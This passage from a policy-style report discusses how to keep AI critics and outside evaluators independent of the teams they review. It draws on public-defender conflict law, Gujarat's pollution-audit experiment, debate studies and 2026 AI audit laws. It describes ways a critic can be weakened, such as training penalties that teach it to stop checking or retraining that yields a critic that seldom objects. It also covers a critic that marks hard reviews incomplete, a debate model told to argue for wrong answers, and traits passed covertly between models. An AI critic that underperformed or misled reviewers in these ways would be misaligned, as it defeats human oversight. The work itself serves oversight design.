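The company could also copy San Francisco's rotation, with software picking at random from a list of critics that have passed. Nobody could then choose a lenient critic for a particular change. But if one critic is clearly better than the others, rotation will give some changes a weaker one, so it makes more sense to use the best critic every time and bar the release team from replacing it. Rotation also helps little if the list contains the same model under five different prompts, since all five will miss many of the same faults.

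The power to write instructions is harder to carry over from human advocates to AI critics, because an AI critic has no professional rules to fall back on. Having an independent author write the instructions would prevent some obvious abuses, such as a line telling the critic that the managers want the change released. But training can override instructions, as it did in the DeepMind experiment, so the independent author would also need control over the reward rule, or at least the right to see it and object.

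### The critic's budget

The comparison between public defenders and AI critics probably holds best for control over the budget, because a shortage of resources weakens an advocate's work whether or not the advocate fears its employer. In one Tennessee county, six public defenders handled more than 10,000 misdemeanour cases in a single year, or about one hour of a lawyer's time per case.

The Philadelphia fees suggest a less visible way to weaken a critic. Developers often want models to reason briefly, and may deduct from the reward for each page of reasoning. Suppose the critic earns one point for finding a real fault and loses 0.03 points for each extra page. If the next page has a 2% chance of revealing a fault, it gains the critic 0.02 points on average but loses it 0.03, so the critic learns to stop. The company might gladly have paid a few cents for that page to avoid charging a customer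 twice. An assessor should therefore check the penalties used in training as well as the limit that applies during the review.

The release team should not set the budget for checking its own changes. A rule could instead set a minimum that gives more computing time to changes that affect payments than to a new button colour. If someone reduces the minimum, the company should record who did it and rerun the critic on known faults under the lower minimum to see whether it misses more of them.

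The Philadelphia defenders' practice of working in pairs does not work as well for AI critics, because a second copy of the critic has the same blind spots. The defenders' access to investigators and experts is easier to imitate, by giving the critic a testing tool or the bank's documents.

### Retraining and withdrawing the critic

The power to withdraw a critic can do damage even if the critic doesn't fear dismissal. If a company replaces its critic whenever programmers complain about it too often, and keeps it when the complaints stop, the company will eventually have a critic that seldom objects. Retraining the critic on those complaints can have the same effect in a single step.

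The lesson about fear applies more directly to the people who run the critic. An engineer who reports that the critic is too weak, or refuses to loosen it before a release, risks their career. Safeguards like those for inspectors general could protect that engineer. For instance, the company could be required to send its board of directors written reasons before a dismissal takes effect. The same rule could cover the critic, so that nobody could withdraw or retrain it without giving reasons and showing its results on known faults before and after the change.

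The company can also keep a copy of the old critic. If someone later suspects that the company withdrew it for being too thorough, another person can run it on the disputed changes and compare its findings with the new critic's. The copy needs protection, because the team that replaced the critic may also be able to delete it.

A supervisory board inside the company could offer some protection by including people from security, customer support and finance, who do not all gain from an early release. But if the chief executive appoints every member and can remove them all, the board has the same weakness as Oregon's commission. Outside members would help, although they would depend on the company for their pay.

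### Who hears that the critic needs more

New Mexico's chief defender could at least say publicly that the office had too many cases. An AI critic can report a problem only through the channels its operator provides, and it may not detect that anything is missing. If nobody gives the critic the bank's documents, it may review the change, find nothing wrong and approve it. The company should not rely on the critic to ask for help. The surrounding software can record which files the critic never opened, which tests did not finish and whether the critic used up its budget.

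How the company treats an incomplete review matters as much as recording it. If an incomplete review counts as approval, the release team benefits when the critic is underfunded. If it sends the change to a human reviewer, the team has a reason to support a larger budget for the critic. The record should go to someone who bears the cost of missed faults, such as the manager responsible for refunds. If the release team can overrule that manager, the company should at least count how often it does so.

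A critic may also learn to declare every difficult review incomplete, especially if training rewards it for avoiding mistakes. That would waste human reviewers' time and might lead the company to switch the safeguard off. The software's record can show whether a resource had really run out, because it does not depend on what the critic reports.

Client choice has no close counterpart here, because the critic has no client. The nearest equivalent would be to let those who bear the losses, such as the shops that use the payment software, choose among the critics that have passed the test. A shop sees only the faults that reach its customers, so it would need the critics' test results to choose sensibly. Elections fit this case even less well, because customers would mostly vote for names they recognised.

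Unlike Philadelphia, an operator can vary these conditions one at a time. It could take a set of changes with known faults and have the release team choose the critic for half of them and an independent manager choose for the other half. Within each half, it could give the critic the usual budget on some changes and twice as much on the rest. If critics chosen by the manager find more faults on the same budget, it is worth taking the choice away from the release team. If only the doubled budget helps, the operator should spend more on computing time before it changes who chooses the critic.

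## Deciding when one supplier may not take both sides

Even if an independent manager chooses the payment company's critic, one supplier still provides both the critic and the proposer. A public defender's office faces a similar problem when deciding whether to represent two people arrested for the same crime, because the best defence for one may be to blame the other.

### Concurrent and imputed conflicts

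A lawyer has a *concurrent conflict* when one client's case is directly adverse to another's, or when there is a significant risk that the lawyer's other duties or personal interests will limit what the lawyer does for a client. Clients can sometimes accept such a conflict in writing, but a lawyer should ordinarily refuse to represent two co-defendants even if both agree.

An *imputed conflict* is one lawyer's conflict of interest that is attributed to everyone in the same firm. If a lawyer could not represent both suspects in a robbery, a colleague at the firm cannot represent the second one either. The rule protects loyalty and confidentiality, since colleagues may share friends, files and a boss.

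States disagree on whether this rule applies to public defenders. *Formal Ethics Opinion 19-1*, from the National Association for Public Defense (NAPD), lists eight states that impute one defender's conflict to the whole office and eight that do not. Courts that reject imputation argue that defenders earn nothing by favouring one client over another, and that a strict rule would deprive defendants of experienced lawyers. NAPD replies that friendship, pride and fear of retaliation can influence a lawyer as much as money, and that a shortage of lawyers does not remove the conflict.

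### Two trials with shared lawyers

In the case behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holloway v. Arkansas* (1978), one public defender, Harold Hall, had to represent three men accused of robbing a Little Rock restaurant and raping two employees. Hall asked for separate lawyers three weeks before trial and again before jury selection, because the men had told him things in confidence. The judge refused both times. When all three decided to testify, Hall could not question any of them without risking harm to the others, so he told them to give the jury their accounts. One replied that he had expected questions and had no speech ready. The jury convicted all three.

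The Supreme Court reversed the convictions. When a lawyer objects in time, the judge must either appoint separate lawyers or take adequate steps to find out whether the risk is too remote to matter. If the judge does neither, an appeals court must reverse the conviction, even without proof of harm. The Court reasoned that the harm lies in "what the advocate finds himself compelled to refrain from doing". One defendant had allegedly confessed to being a lookout who took no part in the rapes. A separate lawyer might have offered his testimony against the others in exchange for a lesser charge, but an appeals court could not find that lost chance in the trial record, because nobody had begun negotiations.

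In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cuyler v. Sullivan* (1980), nobody had objected when the same two private lawyers represented John Sullivan and two other men accused of a double murder in Philadelphia. Sullivan was tried first. The defence called no witnesses, and the jury convicted him. Both co-defendants were later acquitted. One lawyer testified that he had not wanted to expose the defence witnesses before the other two trials, while the second lawyer remembered encouraging Sullivan to testify.

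The Court held that a defendant who did not object must show that an actual conflict adversely affected the lawyer's performance. A possible conflict is not enough, but the defendant does not have to prove that another lawyer would have won. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to weigh the evidence by this standard.

Under both decisions, the lawyer is mainly responsible for raising the conflict. A judge has to ask about a conflict without being prompted only if the judge knows, or reasonably should know, that a particular conflict exists. Justice William Brennan wanted judges to warn co-defendants whenever they share a lawyer, because defendants often do not know their rights. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that nobody can reliably establish what a lawyer would have done with only one client.

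Brennan's position suits AI oversight better than the majority's because a critic that shares the proposer's blind spot cannot identify what it is missing, whereas Hall knew which questions he could not ask. The operator should therefore examine how the two sides are related without waiting for an objection. Marshall's objection has less force here, because an operator can give the same change to an unrelated critic and compare the findings.

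### How defenders separate the two sides

The cheapest solution is to keep lawyers for opposing sides in one office but bar each from seeing the other's files. NAPD doubts that this works, because colleagues overhear calls and see papers on shared printers, and the same chief still decides which cases to appeal and how much to spend on each.

A second public office provides more separation. San Diego County created an Alternate Public Defender in 1990 for cases its main office could not take, and in 2005 added a Multiple Conflicts Office for serious cases. Los Angeles County created its alternate office in 1993 to curb the cost of cases in which the main office had a conflict. Each county funds both its main and alternate offices. San Diego merged its offices into one department in 2009, but the Multiple Conflicts Office does not share client information with the other divisions.

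Where courts impute one lawyer's conflict to the whole office, the second client needs a lawyer from outside it. Courts that reject automatic imputation can look for an actual conflict in the particular case. Ethics committees provide much of the detail on what makes two offices separate. North Dakota's state bar accepted three regional offices as separate because each was in a different city and had its own supervisor, files and computer drive, and the state commission above them handled only administration.

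Montana's bar approved a closer arrangement, in which a county's chief defender moved one of two full-time lawyers into a conflict office. The new office had its own files, computers and rooms in the courthouse, but the chief still controlled its budget. NAPD says that control may be a reason to treat the two offices as one firm. It considers offices separate only if their lawyers do not work together on cases or share files or a workplace, and nobody controls staffing or litigation in both. Meeting this standard requires duplicate managers and equipment, which are hard to justify in a county with two defenders.

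Private lawyers need not share a supervisor with the public office, but they cost more to find and pay, and they may have less experience of such cases. In San Francisco they also got somewhat worse results for co-defendants. Their independence depends on how they are paid. Madera County in California paid its public defender's office $104,000 a year and set aside $15,000 of this for outside lawyers in conflict cases. The office kept whatever remained, so it lost money whenever it admitted a conflict. *Impediments to Independence* (Das, 2019) describes similar pressure on the private lawyers. Some federal judges cut their expense claims, and the lawyers had no right of appeal. In an older Texas survey, nearly half of judges said their peers appointed lawyers known for moving cases quickly.

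The payment company would repeat Madera's mistake if it charged an outside critic's fees to the release team's budget, because the team would then pay for every review that might delay its own work.

### A ladder of separation for AI

An operator can also choose how closely the critic is related to the proposer. The table lists the options from least to most separation.

| Critic | What it removes | What it leaves | Main costs |
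|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, with separate instructions and no shared memory | The proposer's notes and reasoning | All trained knowledge and incentives, and the master | A second run; no new secrecy risk or loss of capability |
| Separately trained copy | Shared incentives, if its training rewards finding faults | Most of the knowledge from the common starting model, and the master | A training run and a second model to maintain; possible loss of other skills |
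| Different base model from the same developer | Some shared knowledge, and shared incentives if the rewards differ | Data and methods common to both, and the master | Building a second model, or accepting an older or smaller one; no new secrecy risk |
| Another developer's model | More shared knowledge, and most of the operator's influence on training | Errors common across developers, and the operator's control of instructions and contract | Fees; code leaves the company unless it can run the model itself; possibly less capability |
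| Human advocates | Shared weights and training rewards, and much shared knowledge | Pay and appointment by the operator; shared blind spots if they rely on the same AI | High cost per review; more people see the code; far fewer changes reviewed |

Starting a fresh session for each side is like putting a barrier between lawyers in one office, but it separates the sides less than the legal barrier is meant to, because both copies still share what they learned in training.

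None of these choices by itself removes the operator's control. Under NAPD's test, all four AI critics would belong to the same firm as the proposer, because one operator selects and instructs them and can withdraw them.

### Mixed and same-model debates

Most experiments on mixing models use cooperative debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, without a judge or assigned sides. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about critics. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 81.5% of studies ran debates using one base model and 27.8% mixed models, with some doing both.

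*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) describes differences between models as the explanation for debate's gains that earlier work supports most consistently. But *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed teams mostly scored between the worst and the best same-model teams. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams did worse than the better model's own team in six of eight comparisons. On hard arithmetic problems, Qwen and Llama together scored 33.7% after debate, against 58.8% for Qwen alone. By contrast, Llama and Ministral scored 62.0% together, against 39.3% and 20.7% in separate same-model teams. An operator cannot predict such results from the models' names, so it has to test the pair.

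*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) allows a comparison between separately trained copies of one base model and different base models from the same developer. A team that mixed two Qwen base models, with every member trained for debate, gained the most from debating, 5.0 percentage points. But a team with a single base model, whose members had received two kinds of training, had the highest final score, 56.9%. A team that mixes base models can gain more from debate and still finish behind if one of its models is weaker.

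The largest benefit appears in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced one of three Llama 3.1 models with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on hard mathematics problems. When the honest models first changed their answers, the share of changes that led to a wrong answer fell from 89% to 35%, and the models' final accuracy rose from 42% to 71%. This may simply be because gpt-oss-120b was better at mathematics. When the researchers instructed it to argue for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 22%.

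By these figures, an honest outsider adds 29 points and a hostile one takes away 20, so adding a model of unknown intent helps on average unless the chance that it is hostile exceeds 29/49, or 59%. That average offers little reassurance if an attacker can choose which cases to sabotage. An outsider can also protect a team that already has a hostile member. When one of the Llama models was hostile, replacing an honest Llama with gpt-oss-120b helped the honest models keep their correct answers. Among problems that all of them had right at first, the share on which they lost the answer fell from 31% to 6%.

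Work on checking answers is closer to the critic's task. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models. They measured a checker's gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and a checker accepts 63 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Then 63 of the 75 accepted answers, or 84%, are right, a gain of 14 percentage points. If the checker accepts 24 wrong answers instead of 12, the gain is about 2 points.

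Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking answers by other models in their family, and most from checking answers by models in other families. Models that were better at solving the problems more readily accepted wrong answers from themselves or their own family. But the study counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families although one company made both, so it does not show how much of the benefit requires a model from another developer.

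A fair test also gives both arrangements the same resources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine published studies of systems in which several AI agents communicate, by debate or in other ways. These systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than alternatives that sampled a model repeatedly or had a matched budget. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, debate 71.5%, and a vote among five answers 74.7%. A company that compares one review with two may therefore credit the second model with a gain that a second run of the first model would also have produced.

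In Song's comparison, a pair of reviews, one by the model that wrote the work and one by GPT-5.4, found 85 of 150 planted faults, while two reviews by the writing model found 64. The mixed pair did not find significantly more faults than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews. On code alone, the writing model's review scored higher than GPT-5.4's, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms.

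Different models can also become more alike when they debate. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), five models from different families produced less varied creative work after a standard debate than when they answered separately. The payment company should therefore have each critic file its findings before seeing the others'.

### Traits that pass between related models

A separately trained copy may inherit more than its base model's knowledge. Nief, Fu and colleagues studied an effect that earlier researchers had found in GPT-4o and other models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and train a second copy, the student, on the rest. The student sometimes names cats as its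 favourite animal, although none of the outputs it was trained on mentioned them.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the model, a method called LoRA that takes less compute, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its general instructions matched those used in training, but in 12.9% when the researchers removed them. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

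*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits tend to transfer together, so a test for one trait could miss another that came with it. The experiments concern harmless preferences, and it is an open question whether a reluctance to report faults can spread the same way. Even so, a company that trains its own critic should avoid using the proposer's outputs as training examples, because this takes little effort and reading the outputs would not reveal such a trait.

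### A weaker critic from outside

An operator has good reason not to replace a strong related critic with an independent one that is too weak to find the faults. The operator may object that such a weak critic is useless, but this is a weaker reason not to add one alongside the related critic.

Suppose the company's own critic finds 70 of 100 known faults, and a rival's cheaper model finds 50, including 15 that the company's critic missed. Replacing the company's critic with the rival's model would mean finding 20 fewer faults, but using both would find 85. If a second run of the company's critic finds only 4 more faults, the rival's model is the better second review. If the rival's model finds only 3 new faults, the second run is better, however independent the rival's model is.

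Song's results show the objection can be right. The lightest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 20–24% of the planted faults per review, compared with 27% for the writing model in a fresh session. Outside reviewers also wrongly reported some real tools or features as non-existent because they did not recognise them. Giving the outsider current documentation may prevent some of these errors.

The company's own critic should not decide which of the outsider's objections count, because it may dismiss the faults it cannot detect. A person or a test that runs the disputed code should settle the disagreement.

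### Choosing how far to separate

The two Supreme Court decisions suggest different burdens of proof for different stakes. For ordinary changes, the company can follow *Cuyler* and ask for evidence that the relationship between the two sides affects the review. When a missed fault could do severe, irreversible or undetectable harm, it makes more sense to follow *Holloway*, presume that a shared supplier is harmful and separate the sides in advance.

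For ordinary changes, let *n* be the number of faulty changes a year, *L* the average loss when one gets through, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ the shares of faults that get past the present arrangement and the proposed one. Greater separation pays when

*n* × *L* × (*m*₁ − *m*₂)

exceeds its extra yearly cost, including time spent on false alarms. Suppose the company has 200 faulty payment changes a year, each costing $5,000 if it gets through. If an outside critic lowers the share missed from 12% to 7%, it saves $50,000 a year. That justifies a critic costing $30,000, but if each fault cost only $50, the saving would be $500.

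The estimate needs a margin for error. Suppose the company tested both arrangements on 200 known faults, and the new one caught 14 that the old one missed but missed 4 that the old one caught. The true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 percentage points, worth roughly $9,000 to $91,000. The critic's $30,000 price falls within that range, so a larger test is worth running first.

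| If a fault gets through | Few faults missed by both sides | Many faults missed by both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss, easily reversed | Same model in a fresh session | The same, unless another critic saves more than it costs |
| Larger loss that the company can repair, such as a refundable double charge | Same model or a separately trained copy, retested after each update | Add whichever critic saves the most after its cost |
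| Severe, irreversible or undetectable harm | Another developer's model and a human advocate, both outside the release team's control | The same, but hold the change until a tool or specialist can test for the faults both sides miss |

The company does not have to try the critics in order, since renting another developer's model may cost much less than building a second base model. Someone outside the release team should decide which row a change belongs in, because the team would have a reason to call every payment change small.

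## Hiring outside red teams and auditors

A company that wants more independence than a second model can provide may hire an outside firm to attack its software. But if the release manager chooses the firm, pays it and decides whether to rehire it, the firm has much the same reason to be lenient as the lawyers appointed by Philadelphia's judges. Economists have tested what happens when the inspected party loses those powers, though with factories rather than software companies.

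### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in air and water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the price factories paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

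The researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement for a random half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. Each of these factories had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

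The colleges also repeated readings at some factories that still chose their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reports remained under the new arrangement, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

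Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year. The same firm reported more pollution at factories that had not chosen it, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new arrangement also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished hardest. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine. Honest reports could change what factories did because the regulator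 acted on reports of high pollution. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the researchers introduced all the parts together and had too few factories to test them separately. The parts also depend on one another. Suppose a security firm expects to lose $8,000 in future profit if it writes a damaging report, and the client has one report in five re-checked. The penalty for a false report must then exceed $40,000, five times the expected loss, to make honesty the more profitable choice. If someone else assigns the firms at random, the $8,000 loss disappears and a much smaller penalty is enough. But random assignment alone would not make a firm do the work if the fee did not cover it.

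Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the comparison group, just when the accuracy bonus began. The researchers did not randomise the bonus's timing, so something else could have caused part of the rise. An operator that copies only the cheapest part of the reform should not expect false reports to fall by 80%.

### How a client changes an auditor's judgement

Many of Gujarat's auditors apparently invented readings, which is hard to do unknowingly. But an auditor can also be lenient in good faith. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases and asked whether a company's accounts complied with the rules. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the accounts 29% of the time and the second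 group 21%.

The instruction was a line of text, with no real client or fee behind it. The auditors also had reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent forms were headed "Auditor independence and bias". Some of them had to work out the correct accounting before seeing the company's version, but this made no significant difference.

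In a second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, made up of the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated the company's value for the researchers, who paid a $3 bonus for estimates within $3 million of the experts' figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

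Some advisers earned a flat fee, some earned a commission, and some could win further business from the client. Their private estimates did not differ significantly by type of pay, though with only 56 advisers the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. In a third experiment every adviser earned a flat fee, and the gap was still about $5 million. Advisers who never met their clients seemed less biased, but that difference could be due to chance. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process moral seduction, because professionals often do not notice how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

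These results suggest that a flat fee may not make a tester impartial if the tester still thinks of the release team as the client. The Gujarat reform changed more than the fee, and it concerned measurements that a second person could repeat. AI testing also involves judgements. Anyone can rerun a test that makes the payment software charge a customer twice, but a tester's loyalties can more easily affect their judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An operator should therefore ask outside testers for findings that someone else can reproduce, where possible.

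### How AI developers use outside testers

A large AI developer usually has its own staff attack a new model first. It may then hire outside specialists in fields such as biology or hacking, who commonly sign confidentiality agreements. Some developers also give early access to nonprofit evaluators or government institutes. In each case, the developer normally decides who gets access and what they may see.

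Refusing payment does not by itself make an evaluator independent. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free access and computing credits. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication, so OpenAI could influence the report even though it had no fee to withhold.

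In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and each switched off some outer safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

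A rival is in some ways a good tester. It has the skills, it does not depend on the other company for its income, and it gains if customers lose confidence in a competitor. But when two companies test each other repeatedly, each can also test leniently in the hope that the other will do the same. The exchange could not delay a release, because the models were already on sale. Models from different companies also make many of the same errors, so a rival that tests with its own model may miss some of the faults that the developer missed.

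Government testers can work without a developer's fee but still depend on the developer for access to its model. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Because the company could refuse, the institute had no control over the timing or extent of its access, and it had no report to publish. British officials and experts could criticise the refusal but had no legal means of reversing it.

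The United States has gone further in practice. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, and that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. So the government can delay a release even though the framework is voluntary. The administration has not published the framework, although Semafor reports that organisations on the left and the right have jointly asked for it. Without it, outsiders cannot check who carries out the tests, what counts as failure or whether a developer can have findings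 changed.

### The law on independent audits

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028. California and New York also regulate these developers but don't require audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law sets requirements for auditors' competence and for conflict-of-interest screening. Developers must also give employees an anonymous channel for reporting problems and send monthly updates to anyone who reports one.

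The audit has a narrow purpose, which is to check whether companies comply with their own published standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). If the payment company were subject to such a law and its policy required only that a second AI review every change, it could pass the audit with three copies of one model. The auditor would confirm that the review took place, even if the reviewer could not see the faults.

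The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than this. Large developers would need a similar yearly audit of compliance. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including for models that the developer uses only internally. The bill is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

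The table compares these arrangements on the powers that mattered in Gujarat.

| | US pre-release access (2026) | Illinois audit (from 2028) | FRONTIER Act verifier (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The government | The developer | The developer, from licensed bodies |
| Who pays | Not public | The developer | The developer; Commerce would write the rules on conflicts of interest |
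| Access | Leading models before release | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, under the developer's security rules | Unredacted records, staff and systems; the report must describe any material limits |
| Duration | Up to 30 days | Once a year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Who can edit or withhold the report | Not public | The developer keeps the full report and can publish a redacted one | The verifier sends the full report to the government and the developer simultaneously; the developer may redact the public copy |
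| Whether a bad result can delay release | Yes, in practice | Not directly, since the audit follows a yearly schedule | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |

The Illinois rule on access comes from Wilson Sonsini's summary. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no Illinois state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. This is a serious gap because the most damaging findings may also be the easiest to describe as trade secrets or security risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could read the full report on request and ask for a review of redactions they thought too broad.

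The FRONTIER Act would also give verifiers a reason to report problems. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This penalises leniency but may also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. Losing the licence would be the main risk for a careless verifier, since the bill shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except those for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

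The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and adversarially test them, but developers can do this internally. A voluntary code of practice also calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a qualified one. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Britain has no law that requires developers to submit models for testing, so its institute can test a model only if the developer consents.

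### The dispute over licensing evaluators

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. The department could then block a model only by persuading a federal court.

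The draft contained no licensing requirement. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on developers' security and on models that escape control better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

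*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the company would revise the draft's limits on state law and that states should keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators. He also defended the role of the courts, because the power to stop a model is substantial and officials could abuse it. Mowshowitz objects that the government's only view inside the company would often come from an evaluator the developer chose. If a court then demanded strong evidence, the developer's choice of evaluator might already have kept that evidence from being found.

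Supporters of licensing want the government to set the goal and leave the methods to competing verifiers. Fathom, which backs the FRONTIER Act, argues that this lets testing keep pace with the science while the government can still revoke a licence. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers this approach to writing detailed technical standards into law.

The Gujarat experiment supports Bullock's prediction, since competition there had driven the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. It also shows the limits of licensing, because Gujarat's auditors already had certificates they could lose. Unlike self-certification, licensing would exclude evaluators who lack skill or have obvious conflicts of interest, but it would do less about a competent evaluator who hopes to be rehired. The FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose its verifier. It explicitly bans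 results-based pay for the compliance audit and leaves the rules for verifiers' pay to later regulations. To get the Gujarat result, the government would need to assign verifiers and re-check some of their work. The bill would let officials order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and these assessments could serve as re-checks if officials ordered them regularly and chose cases at random.

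### Why operators keep testing inside

Operators have good reasons not to hand all testing to outsiders, the first of which is security. An outsider with full access might leak code, model weights or a working attack method, and an evaluator who serves several developers could carry secrets between them. Industry critics have objected to the auditing and data-sharing duties in an earlier draft of the federal bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An operator can reduce this risk by making testers work on its premises and limiting what they copy, but such limits can also weaken a test. Under the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, a developer could restrict even note-taking, and an auditor without notes will find it harder to defend a disputed finding.

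Outsiders also cannot read every change a busy software company makes. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that a proposal in Massachusetts would require an outside evaluation every four months, but such a company makes thousands of changes in that time. The payment company could let its own critic check each change and have outsiders test the critic, the judge and the rules that connect them. A major update to the model would then call for a new test, even if the next one were not due for months. The FRONTIER Act has a comparable rule that would give a verifier seven days to report that new information had invalidated an earlier favourable finding.

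The hardest objection to answer is probably that outsiders lack expertise. The people who built a system know where it is fragile, and they can examine training records that mean little to a newcomer. Few outside organisations can test the most advanced models, and many of their staff may have learned the subject, and picked up the same assumptions, while working for the developers. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to expect a shortage of verifiers, since the bill requires a yearly report on how many exist and whether they can meet demand.

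Insiders' expertise is a reason to have them help with a test, but not to let them decide what it covers. At the payment company, an engineer can explain how retries work while the outside tester chooses which failures to simulate.

### Terms for the contract

The payment company can do much of this without waiting for a law. Its board, or a committee that does not answer to the release team, should list qualified testers and pick one at random for each engagement. The contract should name the committee as the client and state that the work is for the shops and customers who would bear the cost of a double charge. This wording is free to add and may matter, since a single line about who had hired them changed the accountants' verdicts in the experiment.

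The fee should be flat and cover the work. If the necessary tests take 20 days at $2,000 a day, a bid of $20,000 suggests that the tester will skip half of them or hopes for other business later. The company can put the $40,000 in escrow before testing begins, so that the release team can't withhold it after a bad report. The contract should also bar the tester from selling the company other services for a year or two. If a second tester re-checks a random sample of the findings, including parts of the software that the first tester called safe, the committee can also pay a bonus for accuracy, as in Gujarat.

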